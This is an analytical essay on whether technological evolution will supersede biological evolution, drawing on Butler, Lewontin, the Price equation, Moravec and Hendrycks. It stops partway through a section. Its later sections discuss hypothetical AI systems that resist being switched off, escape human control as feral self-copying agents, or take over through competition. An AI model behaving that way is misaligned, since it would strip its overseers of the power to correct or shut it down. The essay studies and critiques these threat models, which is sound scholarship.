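# Will technological evolution supersede biological evolution? Replacement, symbiosis and the picture of AI as a parasite that swallows its host

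## The claim, its source and its terms

Writers on artificial intelligence have disputed for decades whether machines will replace human beings or join with them. They borrow many of their terms from biology, including evolution, parasite, host, symbiosis and metamorphosis. The British philosopher David Pearce (2012) uses all these terms in two sentences of *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He called it "premature to suppose biological evolution will be superseded by technological evolution", and gave even less credit to a "robot rebellion" in which "the parasite swallows its host". He thought the more likely outcome was "symbiosis with AI followed by metamorphosis, not simple replacement".

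The essay is a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a volume that Amnon Eden and three co-editors published with Springer in 2012. The singularity is a supposed moment when machine intelligence passes the human level and then quickly goes far beyond it. Pearce accepts much of what believers in the singularity say. He writes that software runs far faster than genes change, and that people can copy it without limit and edit and test it easily. He also accepts that the human era is ending. He disagrees with them about whether our successors will be our own descendants, altered beyond recognition with the help of AI, or a separate line of digital minds. Pearce thinks descendants are more likely because he expects people to use AI to rewrite their own genomes.

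He calls the forecast of replacement "premature", meaning that the evidence does not yet support it, which is a weaker claim than saying it is false. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh, whose reply follows the chapter, thought the two camps were closer than they looked, since both count on a sudden break in the trend of computing and take that break on faith.

Pearce's sentences combine several questions, and answering yes to one does not require answering yes to the others. Biological evolution is change across generations in populations of organisms, through inherited variation, selection and chance. Technological evolution is cumulative change in artefacts and software, through copying, recombination, deliberate design and selection by users, firms or automated tests. "Supersede" could mean only that technology changes faster than organisms do, that it takes control of biological evolution,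 or that it ends biological lineages altogether.

Whether machines will rebel is a question about agents and what they know. A rebel has to know that it is subordinate and act to end that condition, and a process of change cannot do either. Replacement can happen without rebellion, as it did when cars replaced horses on the roads. Whether AI stands to humanity as a parasite stands to its host is a separate question, because it depends on whom the association harms, and a parasite need not know anything. The forecast that merging is likelier than replacement depends on being able to tell the two apart. Pearce uses "metamorphosis" to mean the change of human beings into something no longer human, with continuity of descent. A reader who cares little about descent may find this hard to distinguish from replacement.

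Pearce mentions the parasite in only one clause and never identifies it. The natural reading is that the parasite is AI, which grows on the money, electricity and knowledge that human civilisation supplies and then consumes that civilisation. Pearce calls the happier outcome "symbiosis". Biologists use that word for any close and lasting association between different kinds of organism, including one that harms a partner, so a parasite and its host also live in symbiosis. Pearce means mutualism, the kind of symbiosis in which both sides benefit.

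Pearce ends his sentence about the parasite by citing the AI researcher Hugo de Garis and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The citation needs checking, because neither predicts a robot revolt in the ordinary sense. The war in de Garis's book *The Artilect War: Cosmists vs. Terrans* (2005) is between two human parties, one for building godlike machines and one against. Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) concerns a danger that does not require the machine to resent anyone. Earlier on the same page, Pearce cites that chapter for a different prophecy, that human programmers will soon become redundant as AI improves itself in ever faster cycles. He may have meant the two names to support the word "superseded" and added the rebellion for colour.

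### Selection, replicators and runaway intelligence

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace discovered natural selection in the nineteenth century, and Darwin set it out at length in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Peter Gildenhuys (2024) reports the conditions that the geneticist Richard Lewontin and later authors laid down for it, which include variation, inheritance and reproduction. Some wolves, for example, have longer legs than others, and pups take after their parents. If the long-legged wolves catch prey that the short-legged ones narrowly miss, they raise more pups, and the next generation has slightly longer legs on average. One round of this does little, but very many rounds can produce new adaptations and new species without anyone planning them. None of the conditions requires flesh or DNA, so people have been tempted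 to apply them to machines.

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in the 1970s for anything that gives rise to copies of its own structure, including its peculiarities. Genes are the standard example, and software is an obvious candidate because people copy it so easily. A replicator evolves only when variants arise and some of them leave more copies than others. A file that a million people duplicate without altering a character is therefore replicating but not evolving.

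Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far exceeds human beings in nearly every cognitive task. Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts from a definition of this kind. Even a strong chess program does not qualify, because it does only one thing. The definition concerns performance and leaves open whether such an intellect would feel anything. That omission matters to Pearce, who holds that digital computers are not conscious and reserves the phrase "full-spectrum superintelligence" for minds that are.

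The argument that superintelligence would lead to runaway progress comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* came out in 1965. *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, on the website History of Information, credits him with the idea, though the term came later. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

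"Unquestionably" is too strong. The definition implies that the machine could out-design people, but not that improvements would then come faster and faster. Better designs may become harder to find more quickly than the designers become cleverer, in which case progress would slow down. Good saw benefit in the machine as well as danger. His paper opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of one, and he later adds the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Pearce uses the argument for his own side, writing that the loop of self-improvement could run in "organic robots", his phrase for living creatures such as ourselves, as well as in computers.

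### Samuel Butler's machines

The worry is older than computers. *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared on 13 June 1863 as a letter to the editor of The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman then farming sheep in the colony. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had been published less than four years earlier.

Butler first says that machines have progressed much faster than animals and plants. He sees "gigantic strides" between the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, and the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day. He suggests that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection does for living things. He thinks watches may one day replace clocks, which will then be as extinct as the early saurians. He then asks which creature will succeed man as the dominant creature on earth, and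 answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

Butler does not expect the machines to exterminate us. Man will become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will live rather well, because the machines will depend on him for feeding, repair and reproduction. Butler wavers over reproduction, writing first that it "will remain always in our hands" and a little later that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. This matters because he expects the machines to treat us kindly on the grounds that they cannot do without us. The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine, and Butler argues that if this has become impossible, our servitude has already begun.

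Butler took the idea much further in *Erewhon*, the satirical novel he published anonymously in 1872. He recalled in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the novel he wrote. The narrator visits a country that has destroyed most of its machinery after a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", and he translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that caused the war. Its fictional author fears the speed at which machines are turning into something else, not any machine that already exists.

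He answers two obvious objections. The first is that machines cannot breed. He replies that red clover cannot breed either without the humble-bee to fertilise it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and people may be to machines what the bee is to clover. The second is that man will always be the master, because a machine that stops being useful dies out. He replies that the servant turns into the master by degrees too small to notice, and that people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would be extinct within six weeks. Machines cannot struggle for existence themselves, but he says they "have got man to do their struggling for them", because people prosper by encouraging machinery and fall behind their competitors if they neglect it. This last argument is the treatise's best, because without the language of scheming machines it requires only rivalry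 between people.

The same treatise also uses the image of a parasite. Its author remarks that the human body is such a "hive and swarm of parasites" that it may belong more to them than to the man, and asks whether man might become "a sort of parasite upon the machines", an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Aphids are small insects that feed on plant sap, so in Butler's picture the machine is the host and people feed on it, which reverses the natural reading of Pearce's clause. Either party can be cast as the parasite because each draws something from the other, so a writer who calls one of them the parasite has to show which of them loses by the relationship.

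The treatise also reverses the direction of rebellion, since "our rebellion against their infant power" means people rising against machines while it is still possible. The writer fears that if people hold back, they will be "gradually superseded by our own creatures", and he complains that many of his countrymen are content with the prospect. They expect kind treatment and a change so slow that no "clashing of desires" will ever bring people and machines to blows, so they see no rebellion on either side.

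It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. Some reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied it in the preface to the second edition and told Darwin in a letter that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a work of theology by the bishop Joseph Butler. The treatise may therefore be partly a parody of what a loose analogy can seem to prove. Some of its arguments do rest on analogy alone, such as the one from the "low cunning" of a potato sending its shoots towards a cellar window, but the arguments from competition and dependence do not rely on that comparison.

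Erewhon also has a writer who defends machines as "extra-corporeal limbs". To him, a spade lengthens the digger's forearm, an umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and man is a "machinate mammal". This is the merging view, some seventy years before the first electronic computers. His one fear is that machines will shelter the weak from competition until the human body withers and leaves "nothing but soul and mechanism". The Erewhonians sided with his opponent and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

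## What it means for one kind of evolution to supersede another

Butler wrote of clocks and watches as if they were species, but he never said what a thing must do to count as evolving. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute heavily to later generations tend to have offspring who do the same. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these conditions hold.

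The condition that fitness be heritable is slightly too strong. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, imagines a population in which height runs in families and tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, but height makes no difference to reproductive success in the next. The population becomes taller even though fitness is not inherited. A later version of Lewontin's list requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait.

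Lewontin pointed out that inheritance could just as well be cultural, and that molecules, like animals, can meet the conditions. He described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. When they added a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so selection occurred without any organism in the tube.

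Lewontin thought that natural selection does not require scarcity, although Darwin arrived at the idea by reading Malthus on overpopulation. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can consume are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. This matters for the question of replacement because one type can increase its share of the population without taking anything from the other.

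### The Price equation

The conditions settle whether a population will change and leave open by how much. The American geneticist George Price supplied the quantity in 1970:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is a trait, such as leg length in wolves, and w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which measures how strongly the two vary together. It is positive when long-legged wolves have more pups and zero when leg length makes no difference to the number of pups. Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring. E is the average over all parents, and the w inside the bracket gives more weight to those with more offspring.

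A trait can help its carriers reproduce and still become less common if it is copied badly. Suppose that half of a population carries the trait, and that carriers leave 1.05 times the average number of offspring while the rest leave 0.95 times. The covariance is 0.025, so with perfect copying the carriers' share rises from 50% to 52.5% in one generation. If one in ten of the carriers' offspring lack the trait, the second term is −0.0525, more than twice the gain from selection, and the share falls to 47.25%.

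Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, writes the Price equation with the covariance alone and treats everything else as a correction. That is often reasonable for living things, but for technology it can leave out most of the change. If every carmaker adds seat belts to next year's models, the average car becomes safer even if safer cars sold no better than others. The covariance is then zero, and the whole change falls in the equation's second term.

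Because w is relative, the equation tracks shares rather than totals. Yudkowsky's example is a gene whose carrier saves the species from extinction. The gene does not spread as a result, since individuals without it benefit just as much.

### Whether technology evolves

Technology meets Lewontin's conditions fairly easily, because products vary, some sell better than others, and next year's model usually resembles this year's. A product's ancestors are harder to identify.

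The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of how new technologies arise in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that new technologies combine existing ones, which in turn combine simpler ones, down to parts that use some natural phenomenon. The jet engine joined a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and no series of small changes to a piston engine would have produced it. Each successful technology can then become a component of later ones. Ten components make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Nearly all the pairs are useless, but the number worth trying still grows much faster than the number of components.

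A mammal gets its genes from two parents of its own species, but an engineer can borrow from any machine whose workings somebody has recorded. "The machine lineage" is therefore a looser notion than it sounds. A modern computer descends from looms, telegraphs and radio valves, and also from a great deal of mathematics.

Engineers also choose their variations with a purpose in mind, but Godfrey-Smith thinks this does not exclude technology from Darwinian evolution. Natural selection can act on directed variation, even when it is directed towards what the organism needs, and he thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance. He adds that selection may explain less of the outcome in such cases. If an engineer has already mostly fitted a product to its use, competition in the market contributes less to that fit.

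Perry Metzger argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky's essay objects that it also matters how much pressure there is. Companies compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its officers, and a chief executive can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after about four generations, then selection that acted earlier than that no longer affects them.

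DNA is copied far more faithfully than companies are. Yudkowsky puts its error rate at about one in a hundred million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage can therefore spread through a population over 768 generations and still be intact when a second gene that depends on it appears. Complex organs need many such steps in succession. Even if companies could copy themselves perfectly, they would have been through ten generations at most by his count.

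Incompetent firms disappear, so the firms we see are more competent than a random sample. Yudkowsky compares this to the night sky, where we see more long-lived stars than short-lived ones even though stars don't pass on their longevity. Godfrey-Smith similarly holds that culling is part of natural selection but does not amount to it without reproduction. Yudkowsky argues that the intricate features of firms come from people who think them up. He estimates that a designed change contains perhaps a thousand bits of information, and that testing it by whether the firm goes bankrupt adds a handful more.

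Faithful copying is also not enough by itself. Yudkowsky considers nanodevices, machines on the scale of molecules, that copy themselves exactly through thousands of generations. The Foresight Institute, a body that promotes nanotechnology, had suggested encrypting their instructions so that changing one bit would scramble the whole. Errors would then hardly ever produce a working variant, so selection would have almost no variation to act on. Yudkowsky adds several requirements to Lewontin's. The variation must be substantial, the link between trait and reproduction must persist, much of the population must be newly born at any time, and all this must continue through many rounds.

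A commenter on the essay raised a good objection by imagining self-copying machines with a separate circuit that stops them after a while. If one copy loses the circuit, its descendants keep multiplying and soon outnumber the rest. That single step of selection creates nothing complex, but it changes the world a great deal.

Both points stand because they answer different questions. Yudkowsky's longer list gives the conditions under which blind selection can build something new and complicated. Lewontin's shorter list gives the conditions under which an existing type can become more common than its rivals, which is what replacement requires. So Yudkowsky's essay refutes the idea that selection among companies or gadgets will design humanity's successor, but not the fear that people will design the successor themselves and that it will then spread.

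### The view that there is only one evolution

Another way to resist the idea of supersession is to deny that technology is a separate process from biological evolution. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that the effects of genes extend beyond the body. A beaver's dam is as much a product of beaver genes as its teeth are, and genes for better dams spread because the dams help the beavers that carry them. In the preprint *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, Rodrigues (2026) applies this idea to AI. He argues that AI systems depend on people for energy, materials and design, while people can exist without AI, and sums up the relation as "AI is us". On this view, AI cannot supersede humans because a phenotype cannot supersede the organism it belongs to.

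Rodrigues is right about the dependence as things stand, but Dawkins's concept of the extended phenotype requires more. Dams qualify because beavers with different genes build different dams, and the quality of the dam affects which of those genes survive. Nobody has found human genes for one chip design rather than another, and a chip that sells well does not spread its designer's genes. People pass designs from one chip to the next as drawings and files, which they copy without regard to kinship.

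Dawkins also proposed the opposite idea. *Universal Darwinism and Human History* recounts his suggestion that songs, fashions and other items of culture might be replicators in their own right, which he called memes. On that view, technology has its own heredity, though it still needs people to copy it. Rodrigues calls it a misconception "by definition" to suppose that current AI can exist without people. But a definition cannot make that dependence permanent, and he allows that hybrids of machine and organism might one day reproduce and persist by themselves.

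### Faster change, control, or the end of a lineage

If there are two processes after all, each of the three senses of "supersede" needs its own test.

One kind of evolution can be faster than another without replacing it. Bacteria have always evolved faster than elephants, and both still exist. Technology clearly changes faster than biology, but that alone does not mean it will supersede it. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the twentieth century. At that rate, it doubles about every two years and improves more than five thousandfold in a human generation of 25 years. Human bodies changed very little over the same period.

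Control is a more serious matter. People have directed the evolution of dogs, wheat and cattle for thousands of years by choosing which ones breed. Two newer methods apply to humans, and they correspond to the two terms of the Price equation. In embryo selection, parents or doctors test the genes of several embryos and choose which to implant. This creates a covariance between those genes and being born, which is the first term. Gene editing changes the DNA itself. If the change is in the germline, the cells that give rise to the next generation, the child passes it on, and the change enters through the second term, as the seat belts did.

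KurzweilAI's *The Last Human* (2002), an excerpt from the book *Redesigning Humans*, says that safe and reliable germline technology would begin an age of "human self-design". It allows that our descendants might eventually differ so much from us that they would no longer be human in the present sense of the word. It treats the question of whether the leading edge of life will move from carbon to silicon as a separate one. This separation is sound because a population whose members choose their children's genes is still a population of organisms with variation and heredity. Human choice becomes a new cause of its evolution, as it has been for crops and livestock since farming began. For humans, this change is still mostly in the future.

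Pearce accepts the greater speed and welcomes the control, so the only claim he can be calling "premature" is the forecast that a digital lineage will end the human one.

### Genetic takeover

Those who make that forecast can point to a conjectural precedent. In *The origin of life and the nature of the primitive gene* (1966), the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were clay crystals. He thought genes made of DNA or RNA were too complicated to have come first.

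Hazen (2005), in *Genesis*, explains how a crystal might carry hereditary information. Clay consists of stacked sheets of atoms, and each sheet can lie at 0, 120 or 240 degrees to its neighbour, so the sequence of angles can store information in a three-letter alphabet. If a growing crystal repeats the sequence and then flakes apart, the pieces carry copies, and sequences that grow quickly or hold together well become more common. Clay surfaces also attract organic molecules and help them react, and some of those molecules might have helped the crystals grow. In time one kind, perhaps RNA, became able to copy itself, stored information much better than the clay and no longer needed it.

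Cairns-Smith called this last step a genetic takeover, in which one hereditary material replaces another that it first arose to serve. He compared the clay to the scaffolding under a stone arch. Builders need the scaffolding to hold the stones up until the keystone is in place, and then they can take it away.

Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of references to the hypothesis in popular science, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who describes the organic molecules as "quasi-parasites of sorts". They clung to the clay and helped it replicate until they could fend for themselves. This is close to Pearce's parasite that swallows its host, except that the molecules became established by being useful to the clay.

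The evidence for clay genes is poor. Cairns-Smith himself said the decisive test is whether the sequences copy accurately enough as the crystals grow. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whom Tyler also quotes, rejected the idea, judging that nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay. The review *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* reports that one set of results seemed to support the scenario but could not be replicated.

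The change from RNA to DNA is a better-supported case than clay. Many researchers think that early life used RNA both to store information and to catalyze its chemical reactions, and that DNA later took over the storage. *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world* describes a computer simulation of this change and treats it as a genetic takeover. RNA did not disappear afterward, and every living cell still uses it to carry genetic messages and build proteins.

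The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines. He gave a talk called "Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway" at the first conference on artificial life in 1987, and the next year he used Cairns-Smith's theory to open his book *Mind Children*. He argued that people already pass on a great deal outside their genes, in brains, libraries and computers. This culture still needs human beings to continue, but machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. In his view, the takeover will be complete once they can manage their own "maintenance, reproduction and self-improvement without help". Elsewhere in the book, he adds that our DNA will then "find itself out of a job" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*).

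Moravec's condition is demanding, and it concerns factories, mines and power stations as much as minds. He expected general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile to be in factories and some homes by 2010, but the robots people had at home that year mostly vacuumed floors. A program that reasons better than people meets only part of his condition as long as people build and repair its computers.

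In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, archived by Elon University, Moravec said that robots will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He is blunter in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, where he admits that robots "could displace us from existence" and recommends that we "bow out when we can no longer contribute". But children carry their parents' genes, and parents do not usually have to bow out to make room for them. The comparison works only if what matters about humanity is its culture and its minds, which a defender of biological descent would dispute.

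DNA's takeover from RNA does not settle that dispute. Cells presumably kept dividing throughout the change, so the line of descent continued even as the hereditary material changed. That is closer to what Pearce calls metamorphosis than to replacement. Moravec partly conceded this in 1994, when he wrote that humanity will have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on one's point of view.

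The machine case is more worrying, though, because a data centre does not share a body with the people who use it. DNA and RNA shared a cell, so a variant that harmed the cell died with it, and each stage of the change had to leave the partnership able to reproduce. AI can spread while birth rates fall, and nothing in the mechanism of the takeover would correct for that.

### How long a replacement would take

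The same theory gives a figure for how quickly one type replaces another. Let p be the share of a population that belongs to the growing type, and let s be its growth advantage per generation. The share then changes according to

dp/dt = s·p(1−p)

This is the Price equation for a trait that an individual either has or lacks, with perfect copying. At p = 0.5 and s = 0.1 it gives 0.025, as in the example above. The type spreads slowly at first because few individuals belong to it, fastest when it makes up half the population, and slowly again at the end because few others are left to displace.

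The solution is simple in terms of the odds, p/(1−p), instead of the share, p. The natural logarithm of the odds rises by s, the advantage, in every generation. A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, whose logarithm is about −4.6, and a share of 99% has a logarithm of about +4.6. Going from 1% to 99% therefore takes about 9.2/s generations. With an advantage of 10%, or s = 0.1, that is 92 generations, which take 2,300 years if each lasts 25 years and 46 years if each lasts six months. The same formula gives Yudkowsky's 768 generations for an advantage of 3%, if the gene starts as a single copy among 100,000 and ends with a single individual still lacking it.

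A short generation can be an advantage in itself. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split into exactly two offspring, one after a day and the other after two days. The first multiplies by 2 every day and the second by the square root of 2, about 1.41. By the formula above, the first type would go from 1% to 99% in less than four weeks. When two types have generations of different lengths, s has to be an advantage per day or per year, because "per generation" no longer means the same thing for both. The 46-year figure applies to people and machines only if the machines gain on people by 10% every six months.

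Even with the units right, the formula describes only shares of a single population, as Lewontin's bacteria showed. A group's share can shrink towards nothing while its number stays the same or grows. If we start with 99 people and one machine, and only the machines multiply, machines will make up 99% of the total when there are 9,801 of them, but there will still be 99 people. Chickens outnumber humans several times over and have a much shorter generation, but they have not superseded humans.

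A type's falling share implies falling numbers only if both types depend on the same limited resource, so that more of one leaves less for the other. Biologists can often assume this about two variants of one species, which eat the same food and occupy the same ground, but for people and machines it needs an argument. In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler expects engineered designs to replace evolved ones because they will be vastly superior, but superiority alone does not bring the two into competition. Machines do not eat grain, but they do use electricity, land and water, and they compete for paid work, through which most people obtain everything else.

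Moravec's 1994 discussion of paid work shows how much the formula leaves out. He expected robots to outcompete people for every job, but he did not expect people to starve, because voters would tax the robot industries and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. The revenue would support people, at least for as long as voters could still tax the companies that own the robots.

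## Whether natural selection will favour machines over people

Moravec trusted voters to keep control of the companies that own the robots. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition will make people give up control of AI step by step, even if most of them would rather keep it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, and his paper is the strongest attempt to use Darwin's theory to predict that machines will replace people.

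The forecast combines the claims that natural selection may become the dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers might build kind systems, but Hendrycks thinks others would build less kind ones, which would spread faster.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long among lions, although no lion intends to spread its genes. Likewise, Hendrycks calls an AI system selfish if its behaviour helps it to spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends to.

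### From competition to loss of control

Hendrycks begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary, and he expects them to keep varying because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He thinks a world of many AI systems is more likely than one in which a single system jumps from incompetence to mastery of everything.

He replaces heredity with a weaker condition, retention, which requires each new version to resemble earlier ones in some way. AI development meets this condition, since developers copy and modify old models and reuse data and designs that worked before even when they train a new model from scratch. But the condition is so easy to meet that meeting it implies little. Yudkowsky's point about spun-off companies also applies, because selection cannot build much on a resemblance that fades within a few generations.

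Some versions also spread more widely than others, and Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, but it became slow and unreliable, people stopped using it, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. Its successor, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome. Hendrycks adds that a product can spread by only appearing useful, because users cannot always tell the difference.

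So far, people are still doing the selecting. Hendrycks then imagines companies that begin by checking everything their AI systems produce. After months without a correction, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give the systems vaguer goals, along with bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses pays for human work that its rivals no longer need and loses business to them. Nobody in the story wants to lose control, and each decision looks sensible to the person who makes it. Butler made the same argument in *Erewhon* when he wrote that machines had got people to do their struggling for them.

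Hendrycks thinks the same competition rewards bad conduct. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its own system only to avoid getting caught. The rival's system has every option the law-abiding one has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes earn more. If detection is likely and the fines are high, the illegal options are worth little, so the argument also requires that law enforcement fail to keep up.

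Animals mainly help relatives and those likely to return the favour. Hendrycks expects neither kinship nor reciprocity to protect people, because AI systems are not our kin and we will have little to offer them once they do everything better than we do.

He also argues that millions or billions of AI generations might pass within one human lifetime. But a generation lasts months as long as people test and release each model. It shrinks to minutes only when AI systems build and release their own successors, and by then people have already lost control. Short generations therefore can't explain how people lose control, though they can explain why people might never get it back.

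Hendrycks does not think the outcome is certain. He proposes giving AI systems better motives, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. He also accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could end the competition.

The argument is weakest in its use of "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, counts an AI system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to interpret. Hendrycks also says that an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless. In both cases, people chose the system because they wanted what it does. The word therefore covers ordinary useful software as well as systems that resist being switched off, and the spread of useful software is not evidence that systems that resist shutdown will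 spread too.

### Machinery with needs of its own

The philosopher Forrest Landry originated a bleaker argument, called substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material that something is made of. The argument starts from the outcome of Moravec's takeover, in which machinery maintains and reproduces itself without people.

The parts of such machinery would differ from one another, wear out and need replacing. Parts and programs that happened to promote their own upkeep and production would become more common, whatever goals anyone had given them. The machinery's needs would also differ from ours. Making chips takes extreme heat and poisonous chemicals, while people need clean water, breathable air and a narrow range of temperatures. Over a long enough time, the machinery would change its surroundings to meet its own needs until people could no longer live there. The "convergence" is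 the claim that all self-maintaining machinery would move toward this outcome, even if its builders had meant it to be friendly.

Supporters of the argument add that people would have nothing to trade for their survival. Machines already do most of the heavy work, better AI would do the thinking, and factories that run themselves could build more machines without people. It would also not be enough for most of the machines to care about us if a small group decided that keeping us alive took too many resources.

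Biology has a partial precedent. More than two billion years ago, bacteria began to change the atmosphere by giving off oxygen as waste, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time. But organisms that cannot tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in the guts of animals, so the change did not end every older lineage.

People and machines also have less to compete for because their needs differ, and machines work well in cold, dry and airless places where people do not want to live. The argument therefore holds only if the machinery keeps growing until its side effects reach everywhere.

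The argument also assumes that nobody can control the drift. Yudkowsky discussed self-copying nanodevices with encrypted instructions, which would hardly evolve, and intelligent machinery could protect its own designs in a similar way. Supporters answer that nobody could foresee the effects of so many interacting parts. That is probably true, but unforeseen effects need not all push in the same direction. In any case, no machinery today can mine materials, make chips and generate power without people, so the argument describes a danger that would follow a takeover but gives no reason to expect one.

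### AI as livestock

In the main reply to Hendrycks, *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, but breeders have selected many kinds of dog for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that bites people is often killed or at least kept from breeding.

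Like Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that both kinds meet the definition, but argue that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. In the wild, animals that look after themselves leave more offspring, while on a farm the animals that suit the farmer do. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's premises are true of selection in general, but his conclusion is true only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

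Biologists usually judge domestication by who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. AI currently passes easily because people control which models are made. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other language models in the wild. Developers also try to remove models that show signs of deception or power-seeking, which puts those traits at a disadvantage.

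*Instrumental succession*, an article from August 2026, argues that it is a mistake to assume AI will behave like an animal, because evolution shaped human minds to serve reproduction and engineers built AI for other purposes. But the article is about a gradual transfer of agency to AI, which could happen without AI wanting offspring.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems for killing, just as people have bred fighting dogs, some of which attack their owners. They also consider whether market competition could produce selfish AI even if nobody wants it. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Security failures exposed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would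 lower its safety standards.

These examples show that competition does not always make a technology more dangerous, but its effect depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. A passenger who chooses a careless airline risks his own life, so he has a strong reason to choose a safe one. When a company replaces its staff with AI, most of the harm may fall on people who are not its customers. Boudry and Friederich are optimistic only on the condition that there is regulation, liability and consumer demand for safety, and they concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors because it has many uses and its workings are opaque.

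Their reply also addresses only the fear that machines will fight us, and not the fear that some people will use obedient machines to do without the rest. By their own figure, people and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Cattle became so numerous by being docile and useful, not selfish. People cleared land for them, and wild mammals lost out. A domesticated lineage can therefore displace others on an enormous scale without aggression. The breeders were not displaced, and most owners of AI may benefit too. But many people will own very little of it, and docile AI could still take their work.

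### When domestication would fail

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI went feral, it might evolve to resist being switched off. A feral animal belongs to a domesticated species but breeds without human control. AI would be feral if it copied itself without supervision, as computer viruses do, and if the copies varied and competed for computing time and money. Over many generations, the systems that did not resist being switched off might disappear, leaving those that did.

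People could release AI into that state by mistake or on purpose. Boudry and Friederich cite the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined an army walling off a huge park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory. The winners reproduce, and the robots become deadlier with each generation.

AI that escapes human control would not necessarily evolve by blind natural selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent systems would plan their own improvement rather than leave it to such a clumsy process. This is a good objection to the claim that selection will shape such systems, but it gives people little comfort, because a machine lineage that directs its own evolution is just as completely outside human control as one that evolves blindly.

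### What breeders cannot see, and what they cannot refuse

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The three researchers trust breeders less than Boudry and Friederich do.

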